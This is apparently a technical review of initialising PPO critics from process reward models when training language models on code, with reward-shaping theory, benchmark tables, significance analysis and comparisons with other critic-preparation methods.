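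*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) considers shaping potentials of the form f(V(s)), where f is any increasing function, and notes that they leave the optimal policies unchanged. The chance of a positive hard label, 1 − (1 − v)^K, is an increasing function of v, so hard labels are safe for shaping when the run uses full returns. They are less suitable for a critic with λ below 1, because f then changes the relative size of the advantages.

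### Wiewiora's equivalence and its limits

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a stronger result for learners that keep a table of Q-values, the expected returns of each action in each state. One learner starts with values Q₀ and receives shaping rewards based on the potential Φ, while the other starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives no shaping rewards. If both see the same experiences and use the same learning rate, their Q-values change by the same amounts throughout training.

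The proof is by induction. Let ΔQ be the change so far, which is 0 for both at the start. If it is the same for both learners before an update, their errors are also the same, since both equal

```
r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ [ Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)
```

The first learner gets the Φ terms from its shaping rewards, and the second gets them from its initial values. The two tables continue to differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions only by the differences between Q-values, as most learners do. Wiewiora states that the result also holds for related methods, including those with eligibility traces, which play a role similar to λ.

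A learner's progress therefore depends on the sum of its initial Q-values and the potential, Q₀ + Φ, so a good potential may not help if the initial values are poor. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this on a 25-by-25 grid, where the speed of learning depended on the initial Q-values even with the optimal values as the potential.

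*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the equivalence between shaping and initialisation as holding only under "unrealistically strict conditions", and PPO with a neural critic breaks several of them. Unlike an update to a table, which changes one entry, an update to a network changes the predictions for many prefixes at once and can overwrite what the critic inherited from the PRM. A shaping reward from a frozen PRM stays in place for the whole run, and the critic has to learn only the difference between the PRM's score and the true value. Shaping and initialisation can therefore lead to different advantages after the first critic update. The policies then generate different programs, so the runs also stop sharing the same experiences.

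In Q-learning, initial values also influence which actions the learner tries. Wiewiora notes that when they are too low, a learner may need exponentially many steps to find its goal, because it keeps returning to actions it has already tried. PPO samples actions from a separate policy network, so high initial values do not push it towards untried actions in the same way.

For tasks with a table of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values instead of shaping. For learners with a limited representation of the state, he suggests that shaping might still have an added benefit, but leaves the question open. A language model's critic is such a learner. One way to keep a PRM's knowledge would be to freeze the PRM and train a second network to predict the correction to its output, though both networks would have to run throughout training.

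Published work on shaping for language models is similarly cautious about the theorem. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, adds a change in potential to its training signal. The paper uses the theorem to argue for the form of this signal, not as a guarantee, because the method only approximates the state's value and normalises rewards within groups of outputs.

### Why the line reward can change which program is best

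Dai and colleagues' line reward adds the PRM's score at each line rather than the change in score, so the terms do not cancel. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer outputs or delay their end. Dai's team saw this happen before they divided the reward by the number of lines.

The division leaves another distortion besides comments. Among failed programs, where the PRM's weight is ten times larger, the line reward can change which strategy the policy should prefer.

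For example, suppose that one approach to a problem passes 30 per cent of the time and otherwise goes wrong in the first line. Another approach passes only 10 per cent of the time, but otherwise goes wrong in the last of 20 lines. With an accurate PRM and no comments, the expected rewards are

```
first approach:   0.30 × 1.025 − 0.70 × 0.25    =  0.13
second approach:  0.10 × 1.025 + 0.90 × 0.225   =  0.31
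```

The second approach receives more than twice as much reward while passing a third as often. A policy that could solve the problem every time would still do best by solving it, since a failed program never receives more reward than one that passes. The distortion matters for problems the policy cannot yet solve reliably, which are also where the line reward is supposed to help.

Rewarding the change in score would remove the distortion. With a fixed weight w, the line rewards would add up to −w times the PRM's score for the prompt, whichever program the policy wrote. The policy would gain nothing by adding comments, because later rewards would cancel any change in score at a comment. However, w would have to be the same for passing and failing programs, and the rewards could not be divided by the number of lines. Otherwise, the total would depend on the program again.

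This protection also limits what the policy can learn from the PRM. Suppose a problem is so hard that none of the policy's programs pass. The return is then always 0, so at λ = 1 the expected policy gradient is zero whether the PRM is used as a baseline or as a potential. The line reward gives a nonzero expected gradient, which favours programs that stay on a promising path for longer. A PRM used as a critic with λ below 1 has a similar effect until the critic, trained on new returns of 0, predicts failure everywhere. Both methods bias the gradient, and the bias helps only if the prefixes that the PRM scores highly really are closer to a solution.

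## What did the code-generation experiment find?

Policies trained with a critic copied from the PRM usually solved slightly more problems than those trained without one. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, value initialisation alone raised one model's score from 27.5 to 29.6 per cent and left the other's at 28.2. Chance could explain any one of these gains, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether they came from the line labels or from the critic's earlier training.

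### Two models, each trained four ways

Dai and colleagues tested Doubao-Lite, a small in-house model at ByteDance, in the 2024 version of the paper and added Qwen2.5-7B in the 2025 revision. They fine-tuned each model on example answers and then trained it with PPO on in-house prompts, including about 30,000 programming problems with unit tests. The other prompts were not about code, and a general reward model scored the answers to them. The critic therefore had to predict the reward model's scores as well as test results, although the PRM's line labels covered only code.

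For Qwen, PPO used a batch size of 4,096 and the same learning rate for the policy and the critic. Training lasted about 300 steps, by which time performance had levelled off.

Dai's team trained each model with PPO four times: without the PRM, with value initialisation only, with line rewards only, and with both. The line reward may have been slightly weaker for Qwen. Its tokenizer often merges a line break with the characters before it, so the team gave line rewards only at the 50 most common tokens containing a line break. Lines that ended in a rarer token received no line reward.

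Dai and colleagues then tested the policies on three public benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, and MBPP's standard test set has 500 basic ones. Their version of LiveCodeBench has 612 problems, collected between May 2023 and September 2024. Each policy generated ten programs per problem at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most likely tokens. The scores are pass@1, the average percentage of programs that pass.

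| Model | Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning only | 67.8 | 58.1 | 24.9 |
| | PPO without the PRM | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| | PPO, value initialisation | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
| | PPO, line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| | PPO, both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite | Fine-tuning only | 59.3 | 59.9 | 23.5 |
| | PPO without the PRM | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
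| | PPO, value initialisation | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| | PPO, line rewards | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| | PPO, both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Value initialisation alone improved five of the six scores and left the sixth unchanged, with an average gain of 1.75 points. When added to a run that already used line rewards, it improved five scores and lowered one, with an average gain of 0.9 points, as the last two rows for each model show.

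The score that fell was Qwen's on HumanEval, where using the PRM both ways gave 74.3, less than either use alone. Dai and colleagues describe the two uses as complementary, and the combination scored highest in the other five cases. However, its gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains in three of the six cases and smaller in the other three. On LiveCodeBench, the separate gains for Qwen add up to 3.1 points, and the combination gained 2.6. For Doubao-Lite, they add up to 0.7, and the combination gained 1.6.

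LiveCodeBench also divides its problems by difficulty.

| Model | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning only | 50.7 | 16.5 | 0.9 |
| | PPO without the PRM | 60.9 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| | PPO, value initialisation | 62.8 | 17.1 | 1.7 |
| Doubao-Lite | Fine-tuning only | 55.3 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| | PPO without the PRM | 70.0 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| | PPO, value initialisation | 67.9 | 8.9 | 1.9 |

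Ordinary PPO made both models worse at medium problems than they had been after fine-tuning. Value initialisation recovered all of that loss for Qwen and most of it for Doubao-Lite, so the better starting critic seems mostly to have prevented harm on these problems. But Doubao-Lite's score on easy problems fell by 2.1 points, which cancelled its gain on medium ones. On hard problems no arm exceeded 2.5 per cent, even though one reason for using a PRM was that an ordinary policy rarely gets any reward on difficult problems.

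The 2024 version also reported results on an in-house benchmark of 245 problems written in Chinese, none of which had appeared in any public dataset. Using the PRM both ways raised Doubao-Lite's score on this benchmark from 31.8 to 35.8.

### Which supporting results isolate value initialisation?

Dai and colleagues ran several further analyses, most of them on Doubao-Lite. In one, they sampled up to 30 programs per training problem from each of the four policies, at a temperature of 1.0, and counted the problems solved at least once. Value initialisation and line rewards each beat the baseline on their own, and together they solved nearly 4 per cent more problems at 30 attempts. Dai and colleagues attribute this to better exploration. The comparison isolates the effect of value initialisation because one arm uses it alone, but the paper gives a figure only for the combination. The policies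 had already trained on these problems, so the result doesn't show how well they would solve new ones.

The training curves for Doubao-Lite also cover all four arms, so they could show whether value initialisation helps early in training, when the starting critic should matter most. In describing the curves, Dai's team report that line rewards led the policy to solve more problems and that combining them with value initialisation did best, but they make no separate claim for value initialisation alone. They smoothed the curves with a moving average, which makes it harder to see whether any arm trained more steadily than another.

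Dai and colleagues report that using the PRM gave a 9 per cent overall improvement in pass@1. Results improved for responses longer than 100 tokens, but were unchanged or slightly worse for shorter ones. They suggest that the policy has already explored short problems well, so the PRM adds little there except a biased judgement of the outcome. The analysis by length compares policies trained with and without the PRM, so it does not separate the effects of the PRM's two uses.

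Better credit assignment should help most with long outputs, so this pattern fits the hypothesis. But line rewards would produce the same pattern, because they give the policy more information when a program has more lines. Training can also change the length of a policy's responses. If one policy writes longer programs for easy problems, for example, its results in the longer group will improve even if it solves no more problems overall.

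The last set of results concerns the PRM's training data. Dai's team trained four PRMs on different selections of labelled programs and used each to train a Doubao-Lite policy.

| Training data for the PRM | Programs | Lines labelled −1 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 838,000 | 44% | 26.9 |
| Without problems where the search found no good prefix for any program | 630,000 | 24% | 27.8 |
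| Only problems with mixed results | 485,000 | 28% | 26.9 |
| Only failed programs with a good prefix ("revised") | 352,000 | 13% | 29.8 |

The policy trained without any PRM scored 28.2, higher than the policies trained with three of the four PRMs. The smallest dataset gave the best result, which supports Dai and colleagues' view that selecting the right programs matters more than having many of them. Within the selected kind of data, however, collecting more responses per problem raised the final score.

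These runs do not isolate value initialisation either. One run scored 29.8, the same as the arm that used the PRM both ways, so the other three runs probably used it both ways too. A poor PRM could have harmed the policy through its rewards, the critic or both.

The choice of data also makes Doubao-Lite's result look better than it should. Dai's team chose the revised programs because they gave the best LiveCodeBench score, then reported that score as the main result. If all four selections were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the four would be about 1 point too high on average. The reported gain was 1.6 points. Qwen is a fairer test in this respect because the data had been selected using a different model.

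### How large are the gains compared with chance?

Dai and colleagues call the improvements significant but give no error bars. We can estimate the sampling error from the number of problems in each benchmark. If a policy solves a fraction p of N problems, with one answer to each, the standard error of its score is

```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )
```

The standard error of a score is how much it would typically vary if the benchmark contained different problems of the same kind. For two policies tested on separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large. A difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error.

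Here, though, all the policies answered the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students taking the same exam, instead of one taking this year's and the other last year's. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

```
Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)
```

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the policies tend to solve the same problems. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, pairing the results by problem therefore reduces the error whenever two models agree to some extent about which problems are hard. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score.

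The table applies these rules to the scores of the Qwen policy trained without the PRM. The last column gives the largest gain from value initialisation on each benchmark across both models, with and without line rewards. All figures except the number of problems are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Problems | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant difference, unpaired | Smallest significant difference, paired | Largest gain |
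|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| MBPP | 500 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 612 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

None of the gains reaches the paired threshold, but the thresholds are too strict because they are calculated for one answer per problem and Dai's team averaged ten. In Wang's HumanEval example, the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4 when results are paired and averaged over many answers. By that standard, Doubao-Lite's gain of 4.7 would be significant and Qwen's gain of 1.6 would not.

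The low temperature probably makes averaging less useful here. Averaging removes only the noise that comes from a policy giving different answers to the same problem, and at a temperature of 0.2 those answers tend to be alike. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does, Wang found that this noise was the larger part of the error at 0.8 but the smaller part at 0.2.

The exact standard error depends on how many problems the two policies disagree about. Qwen's gain of 2.1 points on LiveCodeBench corresponds to about 13 problems. Suppose each policy either always solves a problem or never does. If the policy with value initialisation solved 37 problems that the other failed, and failed 24 that the other solved, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the gain would not be significant. If those counts were 22 and 9, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the gain would be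 significant. Dai and colleagues do not report results for individual problems, so we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

*Eval-Arena* compares thousands of pairs of models and can be used to check these estimates. On an older LiveCodeBench set of 400 problems, the smallest significant gap between two models was 2.5 points, and the largest non-significant gap was 4.8. Scaled to 612 problems, these become about 2.0 and 3.9, so Qwen's gain of 2.1 is near the bottom of the range where significance depends on the pair. On HumanEval the range is 4.9 to 9.8, and Doubao-Lite's gain is just below it. Two policies trained from the same fine-tuned model probably agree more than most pairs in the collection, which would lower both ends of these ranges.

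### How much could a second training run differ?

Sampling error covers only the choice of problems and answers. Training is also random, because the policy samples different programs in each run, so a new random seed produces a different policy. Neither version of the paper reports results from more than one seed for any arm.

For comparison, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026, *Correctness vs Efficiency*) used reinforcement learning to train models to solve competition problems, and repeated some runs with three seeds. The standard deviation of LiveCodeBench scores across seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5-7B, and at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

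If runs by Dai's team varied as much, the difference between two identical arms would have a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points. A 2.1-point gap would then be 1.5 to 2.1 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues trained a model that reasons at length before writing code and tested it on a later set of problems.

Other runs vary far more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. It uses a standard calculation to work out how many runs each arm needs. For a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number is

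```
n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²
```

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the size of the effect. With σ at 5 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99 runs per arm. With σ between 0.7 and 1.0, as in the runs of Zheng and colleagues, detecting Qwen's 2.1-point gain would take only two to four, or slightly more because σ itself would be uncertain. A convincing test might therefore have needed only a few extra runs.

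A significant paired test would not make up for the missing seeds, because it can show that one trained policy is better than another but not that value initialisation caused the difference. Wang compared runs that differed only in random seed and, on one question-answering benchmark, found significant differences more often than chance in the choice of questions would produce.

The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gain. Value initialisation raised ten of twelve scores, but these are not twelve independent tests, because each run was scored on three benchmarks. If the Qwen run without the PRM happened to go badly, for instance, value initialisation would look good on all three. The experiment contains four independent pairs of runs, since two models were each trained with and without line rewards. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gains are 1.5 and 0.6 points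 for Qwen and 2.0 and 1.2 for Doubao-Lite. All four are positive, which would happen one time in 16 if value initialisation made no difference. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the evidence is weak.

### Line labels or a second-hand critic?

Dai and colleagues explain the results by saying that line rewards from the PRM help the policy explore, while initialising the value function from the PRM "stabilizes training and enhances credit assignment". Even if the benefit is real, the experiment does not establish that value initialisation works this way.

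The comparison is unequal because the PRM began as the baseline run's critic and was then trained on programs written during that run. The treated arm's critic had therefore already been through a whole training run, which for Qwen meant about 1.2 million responses (300 steps with a batch size of 4,096). The baseline arm began without this training.

The earlier run alone could explain the gain. A critic from that run would already have learned the usual range of returns, for code and for the other prompts. Value pretraining can provide much the same benefit without any line labels, but Dai and colleagues do not report pretraining the baseline's critic. The baseline may therefore have suffered from early errors that this much simpler method would have fixed.

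The earlier run had also used the same 30,000 problems, so its critic may have learned which of them the policy usually solves. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.9 to every prefix of a solution to an easy problem and 0.1 to every prefix of a solution to a hard one. Its predictions would then explain much of the variation in returns, and the policy gradient would be less noisy. But the critic would value all the lines of a program alike, so it would not help identify the line that caused a failure. Fine-tuning on line labels might add that ability, but one cannot tell from the final pass rate whether it did.

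Neither version of the paper includes a control run whose critic starts from the baseline's value model without any training on line labels. This control would require one more PPO run per model and no extra labelling, because the value model already existed. If it matched the arm with value initialisation, the labels would have added nothing. A clearly worse result would mean that the labels, or at least the extra training on those programs, had helped.

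A further control could separate the effect of the line labels from that of the extra training. It would fine-tune the same value model on whether each finished program passed, without labels for individual lines. The revised programs would not work for this because they all fail, so they would all have the same label. But Dai's team had other programs. For Qwen, they generated five responses to each of 30,000 problems from each of four checkpoints, about 600,000 in total, and kept 165,000.

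Neither version reports how accurate any critic was, whether by giving its explained variance or by comparing its predictions with the success rate of fresh rollouts. Without such measurements, we cannot tell whether the PRM failed to improve Doubao-Lite's critic for problems like those in LiveCodeBench, or improved it without helping the policy.

The treated run also requires more computation than the baseline. Before it can start, someone has to complete the baseline run, label programs with millions of rollouts and train the PRM. Training the baseline for longer would probably not have closed the gap, since Qwen's performance had already levelled off. But the extra computation could have been used for repeated seeds, or for a second PPO run with the inherited critic.

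Dai and colleagues acknowledge that training a PRM is resource-intensive even with binary search. They also warn that the automatic labels can be noisy, especially for complex or ambiguous tasks, and that the method needs an external check such as unit tests, which rules out work like creative writing. They do not list the PRM's inherited training as a limitation. No experiment in either version directly tests whether value initialisation eases credit assignment, so this remains a hypothesis.

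## Do other ways of preparing a critic help?

Several differently worded searches of arXiv found no later experiment that starts a critic from a step-labelled PRM, whether for mathematics, code or agents. One may exist elsewhere, but the only direct evidence found so far comes from Dai and colleagues. Since 2025, other researchers have prepared critics without step labels. Several of these critics were more accurate early in training, but there is little evidence that they led to better final policies.

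The nearest method for agents uses a PRM to compare actions rather than to initialise a critic. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Each PRM label is a soft rollout label, the average return of all attempts that took the same action from the same state. Training then shifts the policy towards whichever of two actions the PRM scores higher. Over three rounds, each with a newly trained PRM, the success rate rose from 64.9 to 88.1 per cent.

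The method has no separate critic, so it does not test value initialisation, but it does show a risk of keeping a PRM fixed while the policy changes. In one run, the success rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent after the first 400 steps, while the PRM's scores kept rising. A critic copied from a PRM is partly protected against this because it keeps learning from new returns.

### Training a reward model to predict its own final score

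An ordinary reward model learns to score only the last token, which is why its earlier outputs make a poor critic. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, keeps the usual loss on pairs of answers and adds two terms. Write r_k for the model's output after token k, and r_K for its score for the finished answer. For each answer, the terms are

```
lookahead:    Σ_k ( r_k − r_K )²
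smoothness:   Σ_k ( r_k − r_{k+1} )²
```

Both terms adjust only the earlier output, r_k, and hold the later one fixed. The lookahead term is the loss for a critic that learns from full returns, except that the target is the model's own final score. The best output for a prefix is therefore the average final score of the answers that begin with it. The smoothness term reaches the same result one token at a time, working back from the end, like a critic trained with λ = 0.

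The smoothness term treats the later output as fixed. If both outputs could change, the best score at each token would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so the scores would lag behind the evidence.

Nikulkov trained these models on about 80,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. To test the intermediate outputs, he compared the scores halfway through each answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary reward model scored the better answer higher 51.1 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Adding both new terms raised this to 84.7 per cent and hardly changed accuracy on finished answers. In separate tests at the same weights, the lookahead term alone gave 77.9 per cent and the smoothness term alone gave 61.1 per cent.

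The outputs are still not exact expected scores. When an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so the model adjusted its scores too little in response to the text so far. Nikulkov also found that early scores were too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones, but even a perfect predictor would show that pattern, because sorting answers by how they turned out uses information that the prefix does not contain.

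A model trained this way can sometimes locate a mistake without having been trained on step labels. When an answer listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10. On ProcessBench, a version trained on mathematics problems scored 44.9, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, though the two started from different base models. A version trained on the general preference data scored only 23.7. Nikulkov's PPO experiment used that general data, so its critic was probably poor at finding mathematical errors.

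### An accurate critic from the first step

The PPO experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow general instructions, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. In the control run, the critic started from an ordinary reward model. Nikulkov compared this with three ways of using the new reward model:

- as the starting point for a critic that then trains all its weights;
- as a frozen critic that never changes;
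- as a frozen network with a small trainable addition, known as a LoRA adapter.

The control critic took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while the new reward model was accurate from the first step. Nikulkov then had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare final answers from the control policy and the LoRA policy on 1,000 prompts. It chose the LoRA policy's answer 33.7 per cent of the time and the control's 34.3 per cent, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.85). In the other cases it either called a tie or changed its choice when the order of the answers changed.

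Nikulkov calls the two policies statistically equivalent, which is a little too strong. With 1,000 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the LoRA policy is from about 6 points worse to 4.5 points better, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. It also changes two things at once, since the new model supplied both the rewards and the critic. The comparison did not include the version closest to value initialisation, in which all the critic's weights are trained. A separate reward model scored the policy trained with that version about as highly as the control.

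Training for 20 to 30 steps with a poor critic did little damage partly because Nikulkov set λ to 1. With that setting, the critic's errors added noise to the policy gradient without changing its average direction.

The same setting may explain a result that seems to contradict VC-PPO and VAPO, where value pretraining prevented a collapse. Nikulkov froze the policy for 25 steps while training an ordinary critic, and the policy ended up clearly worse than if it had trained from the start. He concludes that the frozen steps wasted data. With λ at 1 and short answers, the skipped policy updates would have been noisy but useful. Pretraining helps more when a bad critic would push the policy in the wrong direction.

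The frozen critic produced a policy that scored similarly to the control's. It also reduced peak memory by 27 per cent, time per step by 19 per cent and the policy's drift from its starting point by 26 per cent. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) had already proposed freezing the critic. Its critic learns from the same preference data as a reward model and then stays fixed, and the resulting policies match or beat those from other methods on three chat benchmarks.

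The paper argues that training a reward model and then a critic adds no information, because no new preferences arrive during training. This overlooks what the policy's new answers reveal about the policy. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, notes that a critic's target changes with each policy update. A frozen critic should therefore become less accurate over time. Nikulkov's result suggests that this does little harm when λ is 1 and the policy changes little.

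### Learning from policies of different strengths

Value pretraining normally uses responses from the policy that is about to be trained. Shen and colleagues found that these responses include too few long, correct answers. When their 35-billion-parameter model began training, only 5.0 per cent of its responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct. After 1,600 steps, 61.8 per cent were.

In their set-up, where a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the average value of a 24,000-token prefix rises from −0.90 to +0.24 during training. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses may learn to treat length as a sign of failure, and would have to unlearn this as the policy improves.

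Shen's team pretrained one critic on the initial policy's responses and another on responses from several policies, some of them stronger. Both critics learned to predict the final result at every token, without step labels. The team then used each critic to train the same initial policy with the same settings.

| | Initial policy only | Several policies |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 65,536 | 327,680 |
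| Tokens | 0.74 billion | 7.08 billion |
| Average response length, in tokens | about 11,300 | about 21,600 |
| Average score on seven benchmarks after 1,600 steps | 79.86 | 80.78 |

Early in training, the critic pretrained on several policies had higher explained variance and lower value loss than the other critic. The gap narrowed as the other critic learned from new responses. The policy trained with the multi-policy critic also improved faster and finished 0.92 points ahead.

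This result is the clearest evidence in these experiments that preparing a critic differently can improve the final policy, but it is weak. The broader dataset was also almost ten times larger, so we cannot tell whether variety or quantity helped. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically measure how much results vary between training seeds, and a gap of less than a point could easily be chance.

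The critic had more influence here than in Nikulkov's experiment. For a response of T tokens, the policy's λ is 1 − 1/(1.5T). The final reward therefore has a weight of about e^(−1/1.5), or 0.51, in the first token's advantage, however long the response is. The rest of the weight goes to the critic's predictions for later tokens, so a misleading critic could have changed the average direction of the update.

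Shen's broader dataset and Dai and colleagues' labels both came at least partly from policies stronger than the one at the start of the run. This mismatch did no visible harm once Shen's critic began learning from the current policy. But that critic had learned from actual returns, which lack the extra upward bias of hard rollout labels.

Shen and colleagues also tested different starting weights for the value head. The head has only 2,048 weights, but it accounted for over 99 per cent of the squared size of the gradient in the first ten updates. The table shows the critic's average loss at the start and end of pretraining. H is the size of the network's internal representation, so 1/(H + 1) is about 0.0005.

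| Standard deviation of the head's starting weights | Loss, first 20 steps | Loss, last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 1/(H + 1) | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.1/(H + 1) | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The loss is half the squared error and every return is +1 or −1, so a critic that always predicted 0 would have a loss of 0.5. With the largest starting weights, the critic's loss was higher than that at first. Smaller weights avoided this, but by the end of pretraining the differences were small.

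Raising the limit on gradient size from 1 to 10 made even less difference. It cut the share of updates that exceeded the limit from 99.7 to 12.5 per cent, but the loss fell from 0.38 to 0.20 with either limit. One possible reason is that common optimisers such as Adam largely undo uniform scaling of the gradients. These tests measured only how well the critic learned, so they don't show how good the policy became. Dai and colleagues' critic keeps the PRM's trained output layer, so it should avoid the problem of starting with a new one, although its scores still start on the wrong scale.

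The larger gains in Shen and colleagues' paper appear when the full method replaces a version of GRPO, which has no critic. For the same 35-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 76.4 to 80.5. This gain reflects the combined benefit of having a critic and choosing prompts in a new way, not the benefit of preparing the critic in a particular way.

### A critic from an earlier run

The critic in T1, the terminal agent from Yang and colleagues, came from an earlier training run. Yang's team trained a policy and a critic for one pass through about 15,000 terminal tasks and saved only the critic. They moved it to a run with different tasks, starting policy and reward, where it needed just two rounds of recalibration. Dai and colleagues' PRM also started from an earlier training run, and they then fine-tuned it on line labels.

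The critic's explained variance stayed positive there, so a critic can evidently transfer useful knowledge between runs without step labels. This makes it more plausible that some or all of the gain Dai and colleagues reported came from the earlier critic's training rather than from the line labels.

It is unknown whether the inherited critic improved T1's policy, because there was no matching run without it. The policy's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, rose from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. Yang and colleagues argue that the largest usable improvements came only once the critic was accurate. They point to jumps in the score at steps 70 and 110, when explained variance was highest. However, 6.8 points of the 14.6-point gain came in the first ten steps.

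In Yang and colleagues' smaller trial runs, a more accurate critic did not raise the reward. They suggest that the tasks and their rewards were the limit. If nearly every attempt at a hard task earns 0, a critic can predict that return perfectly without distinguishing the attempts that came closer to success.

A critic could also make accurate predictions by recognising the task instead of judging each step, as could Dai and colleagues' inherited critic. In the main T1 run, the reward was the number of checks passed, divided by 20. Half the tasks had four checks or fewer, while the largest had about 35, so the maximum reward varied widely between tasks. A critic could predict much of the variation in returns by estimating the number of checks from the task's instructions.

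Shen and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Near the end of training, their 35-billion-parameter model's critic had an explained variance of 0.67 when each prompt had one response, compared with 0.37 when each prompt had eight and training discarded prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. Discarding those prompts removes many of the very easy and very hard ones, which leaves less variation for the critic to predict from the prompt alone. Their two smaller models showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

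*Knowing When to Ask* uses a broader test of whether a critic is ready. Before the policy can change, the critic must pass three checks on examples held back from its training:

- an explained variance of at least 0.45;
- at least a 70 per cent chance of ranking a successful example above an unsuccessful one;
- the right sign for at least 60 per cent of its predictions.

All six trained models passed after 1,800 to 2,400 updates to the critic. Fitting the critic took roughly 50 or 110 GPU-hours, depending on the model's size. A test like this could measure how much critic pretraining a PRM saves, before anyone trains a policy.

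### An implicit process reward model as the critic

PRIME is a training method that uses an implicit PRM, a model that scores every token but learns only from final results. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, compared using this model to predict values with using it to supply rewards. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* had introduced the underlying idea, which is to compare two language models' probabilities for the same text:

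```
v(s_t) = β · Σ_{i < t} log [ π_φ(a_i | s_i) / π_ref(a_i | s_i) ]
```

Here π_φ is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model and β is a constant. Training adjusts π_φ so that v for a finished answer predicts whether the answer is correct. The same sum over a prefix of the answer serves as that prefix's value, and the change in v at each token serves as a process reward. At the start, π_φ and π_ref are the same model, so v is 0 everywhere. The experiment therefore tests a different kind of critic, which starts with no useful knowledge and learns during the run.

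Cui's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on example answers and then trained it for 240 steps with several methods. The scores below are averages over five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method, used here without a critic.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 36.0 |
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 35.8 |
| PPO with the implicit PRM as the critic | 36.6 |
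| REINFORCE with the implicit PRM as a reward | 37.8 |
| PPO with an ordinary critic and the implicit PRM as a reward | 39.4 |

Using the implicit PRM as the critic made almost no difference. The average gain of 0.8 points over ordinary PPO came entirely from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 10.0 to 16.7, or two more problems out of 30. On the other six benchmarks, the implicit PRM averaged 40.0 and the ordinary critic 40.2. By contrast, adding the implicit PRM's rewards to PPO raised the score on all seven benchmarks.

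Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. The experiment cannot support a conclusion that broad, because λ was 1. Writing R for the outcome reward, the advantages in the two simplest versions are

```
implicit PRM as critic:   Â_t = R − v(s_t)
implicit PRM as reward:   Â_t = R + [ v(end) − v(s_t) ]
```

Each process reward is a change in v, so the rewards from token t onwards add up to v(end) − v(s_t). Both versions subtract v(s_t) as a baseline, so they differ only by v(end), the implicit PRM's score for the whole answer. On average, the version with process rewards therefore trains the policy on the outcome reward plus a learned score for the finished answer. The fact that it outperforms the critic version does not show that the PRM rewards the right steps.

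The result suggests that changing the baseline matters little in this setting, since even REINFORCE without one did about as well as PPO. It doesn't show what a critic could do with λ below 1, when its predictions for later tokens affect which steps get credit.

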